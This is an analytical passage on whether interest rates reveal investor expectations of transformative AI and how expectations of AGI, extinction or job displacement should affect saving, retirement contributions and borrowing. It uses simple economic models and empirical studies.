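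If faster progress lowers yields, disappointing progress should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news. The forecast probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around releases that showed faster progress. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast was already above 95% after that.

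The study's result holds up under most of the obvious checks. It changes little when any single date is left out, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields were swinging for other reasons. But leaving out some combinations of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, object that a window of six or twelve weeks picks up a lot of unrelated news. They used three-day windows around 26 AI model releases and measured changes in the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Four estimates of this rate rose by about a percentage point or more from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points during the three-day windows.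 The stricter method therefore also finds a fall around releases, so model releases don't explain this decade's rise in real rates. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it.

Their figures also suggest that beliefs about the future explain only part of the fall. The market's real rate for five to ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points over the same days, roughly twice as much as the natural rate did. The rest came from a fall in the extra return that investors ask for taking risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

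### Turning a change in yields into a change in beliefs

To interpret the fall, Andrews and Farboodi use a model with a single typical investor who has γ = 2. They look at the rate investors can lock in today for a loan that starts in ten years and lasts up to ten years, since AI may take a decade to affect growth. In the model, this rate is the sum of impatience, the yearly chance h, and γ times expected growth, minus an uncertainty term that grows with the length of the loan. Around the average release, the rate fell by 0.098 points more than on other dates. The fall was about the same for short and long loans, so uncertainty seems to explain little of it.

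That leaves growth and h. If growth explains the whole fall, expected annual growth must have dropped by 0.098/2, or 0.049 points. If h explains it all, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have dropped by 0.098 points. Any mixture of the two would also fit.

Added up over 30 releases, these numbers imply that expected annual growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally have. Alternatively, h, the yearly chance of extinction or total abundance, fell by 2.93 points. Since h can't be negative, investors would have had to put it at 2.93% or more in November 2022, which is at least 26% per decade. Very few bond traders can have believed that in the month ChatGPT appeared. It would also be odd for investors to become calmer, or gloomier about growth, each time forecasters concluded that AGI was closer. The yields did fall, but this model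 is probably the wrong way to interpret them.

### Why bond prices cannot separate doom from abundance

Even with the right model, there is a limit to what anyone can learn from h. The price of a bond depends on how much investors will want its payment, averaged over the futures they consider possible. A future in which money is worthless adds nothing to the price, however good or bad life is in that future, because owning the bond wouldn't make life any better or worse.

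Two countries could be alike except that investors in one see a 2% chance each year of extinction, and investors in the other see a 2% chance each year of limitless plenty. Investors in both will pay about 18% less for a ten-year bond, or anything else that pays out only in ten years, than if they saw no chance of either (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Someone who saw all the prices in both countries could not tell which country's investors saw a chance of extinction and which saw a chance of plenty.

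Less extreme abundance affects the real rate through expected growth, which is hard to separate from extinction risk. With γ = 2, an extra point on the real rate could mean that investors expect growth to be half a point faster or see an extra 1% chance of extinction each year. Andrews and Farboodi can narrow this down a little because the relative price of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS also moved around the releases, which a change in h alone wouldn't cause. But this doesn't show whether the remaining h reflects hope of extreme abundance or fear of extinction.

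Prices therefore can't help settle an argument between Soares and Musk. They are evidence only of whether other investors share the two men's conclusion that money will soon be of little use.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

The model's weakest assumption is that there is a single typical investor, because the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model with different kinds of household. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

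AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets. If the households that set the price of safe bonds own few shares and depend on wages, they may expect to consume less even as the economy booms. They then want safe savings more than before and will accept a lower return, so in this displacement scenario good news about AI lowers bond yields.

Maresca's earlier model has the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over work, and the AI's earnings go to households in proportion to the wealth they hold when it is invented. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before then. A household that lends money gives up some of its stake in the future AI economy, so it asks for a high interest rate, even though capital earns less in production than before. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without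 this competition.

Both models come from the same economist, a year apart, and in both AI shifts income from workers to the owners of wealth. In one, people respond mainly by competing for a share, and in the other by looking for safety. Without knowing which response is stronger, nobody can tell whether a real yield of 3% is high or low for a world that expects AGI. The evidence from AI model releases fits the 2026 model better but can't confirm it, because yields can fall for other reasons.

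Rich people save a larger share of what they have. If AI makes shareholders richer, they will put some of the gains into bonds, which would push yields down even if everyone expected to consume more.

Another possibility is that AI might make the US government a safer borrower. The economist Hanno Lustig set out this idea with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, after reading the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). When productivity grows faster, tax revenue rises with it but most spending doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that growth 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that growth 0.1 points faster would make the national debt worth $1.3 trillion more. They put the resulting fall in yields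 at about 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another.

If the lower of those figures is right, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 percentage points more growth a year to explain the nine-basis-point fall in ten-year yields around the releases studied. That is far easier to believe than the 0.049 points less growth that the other model implies, since good news about AI should raise expected growth. Bondholders would still be relying on Congress not to give away the extra revenue, as it gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

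But safer government finances can explain only part of the fall in Treasury yields. If they explained all of it, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did. Yields on the bonds of sound companies also fell about as much as Treasury yields after the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, whereas safer government finances would mainly help government bonds.

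Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts doubt on whether the pattern reflects AI progress. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning the company keeps them on its own computers. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by about 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by about 10 around the open ones, so the releases taken together had roughly no effect.

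Open and closed models use very similar technology, and AGI forecasts shifted similarly around both. If investors were reacting to the prospect of AGI itself, it's hard to see why yields would move in opposite directions. They might be reacting to who will earn the profits, since an open model spreads them more widely, or to how much other companies will borrow to run their own models. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, whereas that difference was Andrews and Farboodi's clearest result. Andrews and Farboodi have since added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, and still find that yields fall when forecasts move earlier, though with less statistical confidence. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise in yields around open models is hard to distinguish from the general trend.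 With a few dozen releases in three years, either pattern could fade as more data come in.

### Whether traders would correct a wrong price

In their original argument, Chow and colleagues also assume that if yields were too low, somebody would profit by correcting them. A common objection is that if prices adjust only when AGI is obviously about to arrive, the trader profits just before he dies or stops needing money, so he has no reason to trade.

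Whether that objection holds depends on how long before AGI other investors start to expect it. Suppose a trader borrows a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end, and sells it while its real yield is 3%. He receives 41 cents for each dollar of the final payment. If other investors start to expect AGI too and the yield rises to 5%, he can buy the bond back for 23 cents and keep the other 18, even though AGI hasn't arrived. If that happens five years before AGI, he has five years to enjoy the money, but if it happens in the final month, he has too little time for the trade to be worthwhile, and the objection holds.

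He also has to be able to hold his position until yields rise. If the yield falls from 3% to 2% first, buying the bond back costs 55 cents, and his broker may force him to buy at that price. Even a fall of a tenth of a percentage point costs him about 3%. A trader who foresaw the rapid AI progress of 2023 to 2025, and so bet on higher yields before each big release of a closed model, would probably have lost money.

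Someone who expects AGI soon can borrow at today's rates and spend the money, and can profit from this even if nobody else changes their mind. Chow and colleagues' theory assumes people do this, and the objection doesn't rule it out. But people can't do it on a large enough scale to move interest rates much. Banks turned Colbourn down, and someone who stops saving, like Soares, removes only his own savings from the market. If a tenth of the world's savings belonged to people who agreed with him and they all withdrew, yields would rise only enough to persuade the owners of the other nine tenths to lend somewhat more. Interest rates depend mostly on the people who still want to lend, who are the least worried that money will lose its use.

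So the objection doesn't apply to every investor who expects AGI. Someone who expects growth to speed up visibly over several years, while everyone is still alive, can trade on that view and has time to collect the profit. The objection is much stronger for a sudden catastrophe. In that case low yields are about what we would see whether or not the catastrophe was coming, so they are hardly evidence against it.

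### How far to move towards the market's view

Yields do set some limit on what investors as a group believe. With a real yield of 2.9%, the Ramsey rule caps h at 2.9% a year, or about a quarter over ten years, even if investors are perfectly patient and expect no growth. With the more usual 1% for impatience and 1% for growth, and γ = 1, h is 0.9% a year, or roughly 9% over ten years. These limits assume that nobody is buying bonds out of fear of displacement, which could hide a higher h. Still, it's safe to say that most of the money in the bond market doesn't belong to people who think as Soares does.

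Whether Ann should change her mind because of this is another matter. She gives transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years, and she has to ask how likely today's yields would be if she were right. If AI is not about to transform the economy, a real yield near 3% is unsurprising. If it is, yields would be much higher only if investors had seen it coming and if seeing it coming made them want to save less. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that both of those things would be true. Then the chance of seeing yields like today's is 70% if she is right and about 100% if she is wrong, and her probability should fall to

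(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

or 41%. If she puts the chance that investors would have noticed and reacted in this way at 10%, her probability falls only to 47%. At 60%, it falls to 29%.

The 30% is a guess, but the evidence favours a figure nearer to it than to 60%. Superforecasters and AI researchers, who study the question, expected slower progress than occurred, and there's little reason to think bond traders foresaw more. In March 2026, Basil Halperin, the economist behind the original argument, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's expectations of fast growth hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The argument also assumes that investors who expect AGI demand a higher return, but yields fell when forecasts of AGI moved earlier, so the effect may run the other way. The rise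 in real yields since then therefore gives Ann little reason to move her probability back up.

She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Investors read the same forecasts and news that she does, so if she has moved her estimate towards that of the experts who expect AGI around 2050, her 50% already includes part of the information she could get from yields.

How far she should lower her probability also depends on what she expects AGI to do. If she expects several years of visible, widely shared growth, investors who agreed with her could have profited in time and would have pushed yields up. Since yields are low, a fall from 50% to 40% or lower is reasonable. If she expects a sudden catastrophe, she should lower her probability less. If she expects most people to lose their wages and hold on to their savings, she would predict low yields, so they give her almost no reason to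 change her estimate.

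## Deciding how much to save

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests saving X% of what you would otherwise have saved, where X% is your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive before she retires would therefore halve her saving.

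The rule assumes that transformative AI will either kill everyone or make everyone extremely wealthy, so savings matter only if transformative AI doesn't come. It is a compromise between the views of people who have stopped saving and those who think early AGI is a reason to save more. Its author suspects the right amount is somewhat higher than the rule gives, because there may be no basic income or it may be too small. The author also makes exceptions for people whose jobs AI will soon take and people whose employers match their contributions generously.

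X is too high for anyone who expects money to matter in some of the futures with transformative AI. The wage earner in the completed table above thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving, but she gives only a 30% chance to futures in which it makes money nearly useless to her. If she counts only those futures, she would cut her saving by 30% under the rule instead of 50%, though even a 30% cut is too large for most people.

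### A model with two periods

Suppose Ann earns 1 while she works and nothing once she retires. She saves s, spends 1 − s now and lives on s later. The two periods are equally long, her savings earn no interest, and she isn't impatient. With probability p her savings turn out to be worthless, because she is dead or already has all she wants. She chooses s to make this as large as possible:

u(1 − s) + (1 − p) u(s)

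where u is the utility of what she spends. At the best s, she gains nothing by moving one more dollar from the present to the future or back, so

(1 − s)^(−γ) = (1 − p) s^(−γ)

The left side is what a dollar adds to her wellbeing if she spends it now. The right side is what it adds if she saves it, multiplied by the chance that she will have a use for it. Solving for s gives

s = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)^(−1/γ))

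If p is zero, she saves half her income. The table shows how much less she should save as p rises.

| Chance that savings become worthless | Cut if γ = 1 | Cut if γ = 1.25 | Cut if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 38% |
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 63% |

Every cut is smaller than the probability beside it, because if Ann does need the money, she will need it badly. Suppose γ = 2 and p = 50%, and she halves her saving to 0.25. If she reaches an ordinary retirement, she will have a third as much to spend as she did while working, and each dollar will be worth nine times as much to her. Even with a 50% chance that she never needs it, a saved dollar is worth 4.5 times as much as one she spends now, so she is saving far too little. The two are worth the same when she saves 0.41, because a dollar in retirement is then worth twice as much as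 a dollar today, which offsets the 50% chance of never needing it.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, made the same point without algebra. Annapurna (November 2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether readers had stopped saving or started working less as they came to expect superintelligence sooner. The commenter replied that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because she would then have her whole life ahead of her. In the model with γ = 2, she would save 62% of her normal amount.

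Few people save half their income, and the cut is proportionally larger for those who save less. Suppose Ann's retirement is short enough that she would ordinarily save 10% of her pay. At p = 50%, she should now save 7.3% if γ = 2 and 5.3% if γ = 1. Because saving is a small part of her budget, cutting it hardly raises what she spends now. An extra dollar spent now therefore stays nearly as valuable as before, and she has to cut further before a saved dollar is worth as much in expectation. Under the X% rule she would save 5%, which is nearly right for someone with γ = 1 who saves a small share of her income but too low for more cautious people.

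Interest makes little difference to the size of the cut. If Ann's savings double in value by retirement and γ = 2, she saves 0.41 when p is zero and 0.33 when p is 50%, a cut of 20%, compared with 17% without interest.

### Pensions and displacement

In this model nobody should ever stop saving completely, because they would have nothing to live on in retirement. But most people will have some other income in old age, such as a state pension. Suppose Ann's pension is 0.3. If p is zero, she saves 0.35 and spends 0.65 in each period. If p is 50% and γ = 2, she saves 0.24, a cut of 32%. She can risk saving less because the pension protects her from destitution. With γ = 1 she saves 0.13, a cut of 62%, so she would save too much if she followed the X% rule.

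With a pension, it can be right to save nothing. For Ann, it is right once p passes 91% if γ = 2, or 70% if γ = 1. Money already in a retirement account works like a pension as long as she leaves it there. If her pension and existing savings will together provide 0.6, she should stop contributing once p passes 64% if γ = 2, or 40% if γ = 1. Soares's decision to stop contributing therefore doesn't require near certainty of doom, provided he would have enough to live on if he is wrong.

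A pension can also fail. A government that relies on taxes on wages may be unable to pay pensions once AI has replaced most workers, and a company pension may disappear with the company. Suppose Ann still gives a 50% chance to worthless money, but adds a 20% chance that AI costs her the pension and leaves her with only her savings. The remaining 30% is an ordinary retirement. With γ = 2, the best s now satisfies

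(1 − s)^(−2) = 0.3 (s + 0.3)^(−2) + 0.2 s^(−2)

and she should save about 0.35, just as she would if she had never heard of AI.

| What Ann expects | Saving if γ = 2 | Saving if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary retirement | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50% chance that money is worthless | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| The same, and 10% chance that she loses her pension | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| The same, and 20% chance that she loses her pension | 0.35 | 0.25 |

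In the last row, Ann gives AI a 70% chance of upending her retirement. Under the X% rule she would save less than a third of the normal amount, but in the model she saves all of it if γ = 2 and over two thirds of it if γ = 1. An extra dollar is worth more than three times as much to her without a pension as with one, so a 20% chance of losing her pension affects her decision more than twice as much as a 30% chance of an ordinary retirement. Someone who is unsure how much to save because of AI should therefore think less about the exact chance of extinction and more about what she would live on if she survived but lost her wages and pension because of AI.

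The result assumes that her savings survive when the pension doesn't, and that nothing replaces the pension. If the government replaced it with a basic income of 0.3, she would go back to saving 0.24. If her savings tripled in value in the displacement scenario, she would save 0.27 (with γ = 2), because a smaller amount would be enough. The Effective Altruism Forum post predicts something similar, with savings growing rapidly and living costs falling. Such growth is plausible for someone who owns shares in the companies that gain, but not for someone with cash in a bank account.

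AI could also make retirement longer. In a January 2026 Bloomberg column responding to Musk, the economist Allison Schrager argued that if AI cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and human carers may become more expensive. In the model with γ = 2, a retirement that lasts 41% longer, say 28 years instead of 20, offsets the effect of a 50% chance that money becomes worthless. The offset is smaller if people who live longer also work longer, or if AI has replaced human carers.

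Someone may also want to save more to get ahead of other people. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households share the income from AI labour in proportion to their wealth, so each one saves more to get a larger share. Because they all do this, nobody gets ahead, and they have all given up consumption for nothing. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

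But a household's share of the AI income may rise faster than its wealth, and Maresca thinks there is good reason to expect this. If so, most of the income goes to the very richest households, and a family with modest savings gains almost nothing by saving a little more. The competition therefore gives people who are already rich a stronger reason to save than it gives others. A worker's reason to save is to avoid destitution. One reply to Annapurna argued that expecting a "permanent underclass" to form is not a reason to save less, because a person who expects one should try to stay out of it.

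### Individual death and extinction

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, a 1965 paper by the economist Menahem Yaari, shows how people should save when they don't know how long they will live. For someone with no heirs and no insurance, the yearly chance of dying has the same effect as extra impatience. In the model above, p has this effect too.

Yaari also showed that an annuity can cancel this effect. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a person's savings and pays an income for life in return. Suppose half of a large group of savers will die before they retire. The insurer can pay each survivor two dollars for every dollar she put in, because it keeps the savings of those who die. Ann would then save a third of her income and live on two thirds both now and in retirement. Without the annuity, and with γ = 2, she would save 0.41 of her income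 and have only that much to live on in retirement.

No insurer can offer this against extinction, because either everyone dies at once and there are no survivors to receive the money, or nobody dies and there is no extra money to share out. So Ann has to choose between spending more now and saving more for her old age.

A parent with a fatal illness may keep saving for her children, but a parent who expects everyone to die has no such reason to save. Studies of illness are therefore an imperfect guide to what people who fear AI will do.

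### How people save when they expect disaster

The fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent, because nuclear war threatened everyone at once. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the figure was 29%. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to compare people who feared nuclear war with people who didn't. Those who were more afraid were less likely to be saving, more likely to be drawing down their savings, and planned to save less. These differences remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological factors.

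A comparison like this can show that fear of war and low saving go together, but not that fear is the cause. A gloomy or restless person may both worry about war and be bad at saving, and controls remove such differences only as far as a telephone survey can measure them. The sample was also small, at 431 people. Slemrod had earlier found that among 19 OECD countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where people thought war was more likely. That is even weaker evidence about causes, because countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and the ages of their people. The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues says the 1990 surveys linked fear of war to higher saving, but Russett and Slemrod reported the reverse.

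Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. He saw secret intelligence estimates of Soviet missile forces and couldn't believe that the world would escape nuclear war for long. He and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, didn't join RAND's "extremely generous retirement plan" because they didn't expect to live to collect on it. Ellsberg describes the decision in *The Doomsday Machine*, in a passage quoted in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026).

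Ellsberg lived to 92, but his decision to give up a pension wasn't necessarily foolish, since a catastrophe was possible and he could only use the information he had. Still, the estimates that frightened him greatly overstated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. The story shows that well-informed people have given up pensions because they expected a catastrophe, but not how many of their colleagues did the same, and Ellsberg was recalling it decades later.

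#### Illness and life expectancy

Studies of illness are better at separating cause from effect. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2018) looks at Malawi, where the government began to offer free AIDS drugs at existing clinics in 2004, so some people happened to live near treatment and others didn't. Baranov and Kohler compared how the two groups' saving changed once the drugs arrived. Halving the distance to a clinic, about 6 kilometres for the average person, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points and added about six years to how long people expected to live.

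People without HIV responded in much the same way, although they needed no treatment, and reported earnings didn't change. This suggests that people saved more because they expected to live longer, although Baranov and Kohler couldn't rule out that relief from stress played some part. They had not been able to predict whether saving would rise or fall, because a longer life can mean more years of old age to pay for but also more years of work, which reduces the need to save.

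They estimated that each additional year of expected life raised the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. If a person with 40 years left comes to believe there is a 50% chance that everyone will die soon, her life expectancy falls by about 20 years. The same ratio would lower her saving rate by 4 points, for example from 10% of her income to 6%. This falls between the model's answers for γ = 1 and γ = 2. The agreement is encouraging, but it relies on extrapolating from subsistence farmers in one of the world's poorest countries, who were gaining years of life, to people elsewhere who expect to lose them.

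News about survival can change how much people save only if it changes what they believe. Baranov and Kohler cite another HIV study, by Rebecca Thornton, in which people who learned their test results changed their beliefs only briefly, so Thornton couldn't detect any effect on saving. By contrast, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave accurate survival odds to people in Malawi who had been too pessimistic about their own. According to Chow and colleagues, those people invested more in crops and livestock.

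Bad news also leads some people to spend their savings. Fernström (2018) used Swedish government records to follow people's savings after a sudden illness had lowered their chance of survival. The young, rich and healthy ran down their savings, while the old, poor and unhealthy did not, though many of the poor had little to run down. Parents didn't spend their savings either, which fits the idea that they were keeping them for their children. Extinction would remove that reason to save, so the study may understate how parents who fear it would respond.

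Some people who learn they will probably die early invest less in their own future earnings. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually kills in late middle age. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey compared people who had the same chance of carrying the gene but then learned whether they did. Carriers completed less education and job training, and Chow and colleagues report that carriers who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The same reasoning applies to financial saving, because a degree also costs money now and pays off over decades.

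#### People who expect AGI

Nobody seems to have surveyed how much AI workers save, but some have described quite different choices in interviews. Business Insider spoke to AI researchers who had stopped saving for retirement, some of whom planned to spend what they had within a few years. 不懂经 (2026) republished the interviews in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. Kokotajlo told the magazine that he had less money each year than the year before, which fits his view that money is valuable to him only while he can still influence how AI turns out. Another researcher, who put the chance of a threat to all humanity within a few years at about 50%, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and was building a shelter against engineered diseases. He expected the shelter, with air filters and three years' tinned food, to cost less than $10,000.

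Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) interviewed Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He wasn't contributing to his 401(k), because he wanted to be able to reach his money if AI caused an armed conflict or some other disaster. This affected where he kept his savings, but not necessarily how much he saved. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon had decided not to save for their children's college education, which they thought AI would make pointless, and were taking an expensive additional holiday. Joshua Clymer, a student on leave from Columbia, had made a similar choice about his own degree.

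Journalists look for people who have done something unusual, so these interviews can show the range of reasons but not how common they are. The LessWrong thread drew two replies in its first few hours, both arguing against cutting savings. One of the people who replied said he was trying to be more careful with money because he expected strange times. The thread may have missed people who had stopped saving, either because they didn't see the question or because they didn't want to answer it.

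There is better data on ordinary workers who fear for their jobs. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses two waves of a national survey, from December 2024 and December 2025. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, it finds that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. The standard theory of precautionary saving implies the opposite, that people who fear losing their jobs should save more.

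This doesn't show that the workers thought money would lose its value. They may already have been short of money or have expected to lose their jobs within the year. Among workers who could afford less than they could a year earlier, 35% expected to save a smaller share. The survey also counted planned investments separately from planned savings, so a worker who moved her savings into shares could appear to be saving less. Only about a tenth of the roughly 1,300 panel members feared for their own jobs in 2025. The survey also recorded what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did. Still, it's a warning for anyone who relies on the displacement argument, because the people who most need savings may find it hardest to build them up.

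### Choosing where to keep retirement savings

After deciding how much to save, people still have to decide whether to put it in a retirement account. Many employers add money when their workers contribute. Suppose Ann's employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, she can't touch the money until she retires, and a dollar would be equally useful to her then and now. She should contribute as long as the chance of money becoming worthless by then is below one third, since two thirds of $1.50 is a dollar. If the employer adds a full dollar, the limit is one half. If she would otherwise be poor in old age, both limits are higher.

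Ann can usually withdraw the money sooner than this assumes. In the United States, someone who leaves her employer can generally withdraw her 401(k) before the age of 59½ if she pays income tax and a 10% penalty. After the penalty, Ann's dollar and the employer's 50 cents would leave her $1.35 before income tax, compared with $1 if she had taken the dollar as pay. She should refuse the match only if she thinks there is more than a 26% chance that money will become worthless before she can withdraw it. Many employers let workers keep the employer's contribution only after a few years in the job, so someone who expects to leave or die before then should value it less.

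Even without a match, the penalty matters less than it seems if a saver withdraws because she has lost her job. Suppose she pays 24% tax on her last dollar of income while she works, and 12% once her income has fallen. She keeps 76 cents of a dollar taken as pay, but 78 cents of a dollar she puts into the account and withdraws after losing her job, once she has paid the 12% tax and the 10% penalty. The money also grows untaxed while it is in the account. So Hendrycks's objection to the 401(k) is weaker for an AI disaster that begins with him losing his job than for one in which he needs cash within days. The objection is stronger in Britain, where most people can't draw a private pension before they are 55, or 57 from April 2028.

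An emergency fund should hardly change. Ann keeps it for a broken boiler or a few months without work, and she will probably use it within a year or two, when money is still likely to have its usual value. Even if she thinks there is a 6.7% chance each year that everyone dies, a fund she expects to use within a year shrinks by less than 2% in the model with γ = 2. If she also thinks AI might take her job, she has reason to hold more than the usual few months' expenses, because everyone else in her line of work may be looking for a job at the same time.

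### Revising the plan, and how age changes it

Each year, Ann can reconsider how much to save, so she doesn't have to settle her whole retirement now. Most changes in the forecasts will call for only a small adjustment. If her p rises from 50% to 60%, for example, her saving falls by 6% in the model with γ = 2. News about her own job or pension should usually matter more than a change in the forecasts.

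A small cut in saving is also easier to make up than a complete stop. Suppose a 25-year-old plans to save the same sum every year until she is 65, at a real return of 5%. If she saves nothing for the first ten years, she will retire with 45% less unless she saves 82% more in each of the next thirty. If she instead cuts her saving by 17% for those ten years, she will retire with 8% less unless she saves 14% more afterwards. Either way, she needs wages to catch up, and she may not have them if AI is what went wrong. If she saves too much, she can spend more later, provided she is still alive.

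The X% rule cuts saving more for younger people, because AGI has more time to arrive before they retire. The table compares the rule with the two-period model (with γ = 2 and no pension) for people who plan to retire at 65. It uses the median expert's forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Age in 2026 | Retires in | Chance of AGI by then | Saving under the X% rule | Saving in the model |
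|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2039 | 20% | 80% of normal | 94% of normal |
| 41 | 2050 | 40% | 60% of normal | 87% of normal |
| 26 | 2065 | 60% | 40% of normal | 77% of normal |

These figures rest on the assumption that money is worthless in every future with AGI, so they exaggerate the cut for most people. But the rule also uses too early a date for the 52-year-old, who will spend her savings over the 20 or 30 years after 2039. AGI may arrive during that time, so the money she is keeping for her eighties is more likely to be useless than the money for her first year of retirement. This gives her a reason to plan on spending somewhat more in her sixties and less in her eighties, as long as she could still manage if AGI never came.

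The 26-year-old has the most to lose from displacement, because nearly everything she will ever own depends on her wages over the next 39 years, and she has little to live on if they stop. The 52-year-old has only 13 years of wages left to earn and has probably built up some savings and pension rights. If the younger woman expects AI to take her job in her thirties, the table is a poor guide for her, because her wages would stop long before 2065 and she has only a short time to save for the years without them.

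## Borrowing, spending early and giving early

Someone who has already stopped saving can also borrow against future income. This looks attractive if she expects everyone to be dead or rich by the time the debt falls due. Kokotajlo wrote in *How can I bet on short timelines?* (2020) that a low-interest loan would suit him better than a bet at any odds. When someone suggested that he take $100 and repay $1,000 in 2035, he replied that with a loan he would owe about $130.

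### When a loan is worth taking

Suppose Ann must repay R dollars, after inflation, for each dollar she borrows. If v is what an extra dollar is worth to her now, the loan is worth taking when

v > R × (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is her average dollar weight on the day she repays.

Bankrate's *What is the average personal loan rate for December 2026?* (2026) gives an average of 12.48% for an American with a credit score of 700 who borrows $5,000 for three years. With monthly compounding and 3% inflation, the real rate is about 9.9% a year, so a dollar borrowed now costs $1.33 in today's money after three years. If v is 1, the loan is worth taking only if Ann's average weight has fallen below 0.75 by then. If she expects that either life will go on as usual or money will become worthless, she needs to believe there is a 25% chance of money becoming worthless within three years,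 or about 9% a year.

| Type of loan | Interest rate | Yearly chance of worthless money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan, excellent credit | 5.96% | 3% |
| Personal loan, average | 12.48% | 9% |
| Credit card | 20% | 16% |
| Personal loan, bad credit | 36% | 28% |

An even chance of extinction within ten years (6.7% a year) would justify the cheapest loan but not the average one.

Fear of displacement makes borrowing much less attractive. If Ann adds a 5% chance of losing half her consumption within the three years, when a dollar would have a weight of 4, the chance of money becoming worthless has to be 40% rather than 25% to justify her borrowing. The wage earner in the completed table has an average weight of 0.91, so she should refuse any loan that costs more than 10% in total after inflation. Over ten years that is less than 1% a year, and even the US government pays about 3%.

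### Why few people borrow much

Even with a good loan, Ann soon stops gaining from borrowing more, because each extra dollar she spends now benefits her less than the one before. Suppose she has three years to enjoy the money, after which there is an even chance that everyone dies. If they don't, she repays $1.33 for each dollar over the following three years. With γ = 2, she does best to borrow about 9% of what she ordinarily spends, and with γ = 1 about 17%. With γ = 2, the loan does her as much good as having 1% more to spend each year. Even though she thinks she has a 50% chance of dying in three years, that gain is so small that the loan would hardly be worth the trouble of arranging.

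People who want to borrow more than this usually can't. Andy Jones, replying to Kokotajlo, pointed out that most lenders will offer only slightly more than a borrower can put up as collateral, because they can't tell the borrower from any other gambler. Companies with risky plans raise money by selling shares instead, which give investors part of the gains. Jones suggested that someone with a plan for making AI safer should apply to a charitable funder, who would accept a better future instead of repayment.

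Banks had turned Greg Colbourn down, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency. He could also have sold it and spent the proceeds. Borrowing instead makes sense only if he expects its price to rise faster than the 10% or so he pays in interest, so much of the decision is a bet on cryptocurrency.

He might also lose that bet before he learns whether he was right about AI. Suppose he borrows $50,000 against $100,000 of cryptocurrency, and the lender sells it if the debt reaches 80% of its value. At first, a 37.5% fall in price would trigger a sale. After three years of unpaid interest at 10%, the debt is about $66,600, and a 17% fall from the starting price is enough. Colbourn named a 50% crash as the danger.

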